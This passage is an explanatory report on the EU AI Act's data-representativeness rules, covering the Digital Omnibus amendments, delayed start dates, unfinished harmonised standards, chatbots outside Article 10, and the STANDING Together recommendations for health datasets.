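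The lawmakers justify the intrusion as a way to protect people from discrimination. IAPP's *The AI Act's debiasing exception to the GDPR*, which discusses the original exception, cautions that having ethnicity data does not always make it possible to build a non-discriminatory system. In the hiring example, the data could reveal a 10-point gap that the company has no good way to close. The data would still help the company decide whether to sell the tool.

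### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Omnibus did not change the wording on representative data or on the setting in which a system is used. It mainly changed who may use sensitive data and when the high-risk rules begin.

Article 4a extends the exception to deployers, the organisations that use an AI system, and to providers of AI systems and models that are not high-risk. A hospital can now check the ranking tool on its own applicants, and a chatbot developer can check for bias against a religious group. The six conditions also apply to these deployers and providers, but the article states explicitly that the permission does not oblige them to look for bias.

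The Commission had proposed a looser test, under which such processing need only be necessary. The EU's data protection authorities objected in January 2026 that it should remain strictly necessary, the National Law Review reports. Lawmakers restored the stricter test, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). They wanted the permission to be available before the high-risk duties begin, so that providers could prepare.

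| | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The European Parliament and Council blame the delay partly on missing technical standards. They also clarify that if a provider has lawfully put even one unit of a system on the market before the cut-off date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company could therefore release a hiring tool with poor data in the autumn of 2027 and keep selling it after the cut-off. Because developers update models often, the effect of this exemption will depend heavily on how much retraining counts as a significant change.

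### The unfinished standards

Much of what "sufficiently representative" means in practice will depend on European standards. Companies don't have to follow them, but once the European Commission has approved a harmonised standard and listed it in the EU's Official Journal, any system that meets it gets a "presumption of conformity". The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the authorities then have to prove that the system breaks the law.

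*Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), co-produced by the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC), describes the two draft standards most relevant to the requirement of representative data. prEN 18284 defines ways to measure qualities of a dataset such as its representativeness and completeness. prEN 18283 covers assessing and treating unintended bias, whether it comes from the data or the algorithm's design. As of February 2026, the drafters aimed to send both to the Commission by 15 June, before a public consultation.

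In July 2026, Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg, still listed both as under development. By October, the standards bodies had published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management, according to EPRS's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the European Parliament's research service updated that month. The bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

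The quality management standard is a rough guide to how long the two data standards may take. Its consultation closed at the end of January 2026 with 1,288 comments and too few votes in favour, and according to the timeline, the standard came out about nine months later. If the data standards take as long, they could arrive only shortly before the hiring rules begin in December 2027, and the Commission would still have to review them.

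The drafting is also hard for outsiders to follow because the projects are confidential. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters here because a rule about how many people from a small group a dataset needs is partly a decision about how much uncertainty that group should bear.

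### Chatbots outside the article

Article 10 does not apply to a general-purpose chatbot unless the chatbot is part of a high-risk system. It therefore does not require the developer of an ordinary chatbot to recruit raters from every age group, keep African American English in the training text or test the chatbot on questions that Nigerians ask.

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models focus on documentation. Developers must record how they obtained, selected and filtered their training data and how they looked for biases, and give these records to the authorities on request. They must also publish a summary of the training content. A regulator could use the records to investigate what a filter removed, as Dodge and colleagues did for C4, but developers do not have to show that the remaining data is representative.

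The scope of Article 10 is less clear when a company builds its hiring tool on somebody else's language model. The finished tool is high-risk, so its test data should meet the article's requirements, as should any data the company uses to train the model further. It is uncertain whether the article also covers the billions of web pages used to train the original model, and the company could hardly check them. The Act requires the company and the model's supplier to agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance. Such an agreement may produce better documentation, but it cannot make an existing corpus representative.

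Article 10 sets standards for data but does not require equal error rates, even for high-risk systems. Article 13 requires the instructions for use to report performance for specific groups "when appropriate". A hospital could learn from these instructions that a tool works worse for some applicants, even though the tool's data met every requirement.

### STANDING Together and missing patients

Health researchers have taken a different approach, which relies on openness about a dataset's gaps. In December 2024, Alderman, Palmer and colleagues published the voluntary STANDING Together recommendations, to which more than 350 people from 58 countries contributed. Some of the 29 recommendations are for people who assemble health datasets, and the rest are for those who use the data to build or test AI systems.

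Dataset creators should describe who is in the data, which groups are missing or underrepresented, and why. Anyone who uses the dataset should identify the groups at risk of worse care and check how the system performs for them. For example, if a collection of skin photographs has few pictures of dark skin because the clinics that supplied it treated mostly white patients, its creators might document this. A developer could then look for other data or warn doctors about the gap.

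Article 10 also requires providers of high-risk systems to identify gaps, but they may be working years after somebody else collected the data, when it may be impossible to find out who was left out. STANDING Together starts with the people who collected the data, who still know which patients are missing and whose notes can help every later user of the dataset. However, a hospital can ignore it without penalty, and a developer can read that a group is missing and use the data anyway. The two approaches therefore work best together, with good documentation giving providers the evidence they need to comply with the law. For AI in medical devices, the legal duty does not begin until August 2028, so until then the disclosure of missing patients will depend largely on voluntary efforts and existing rules for medical products.
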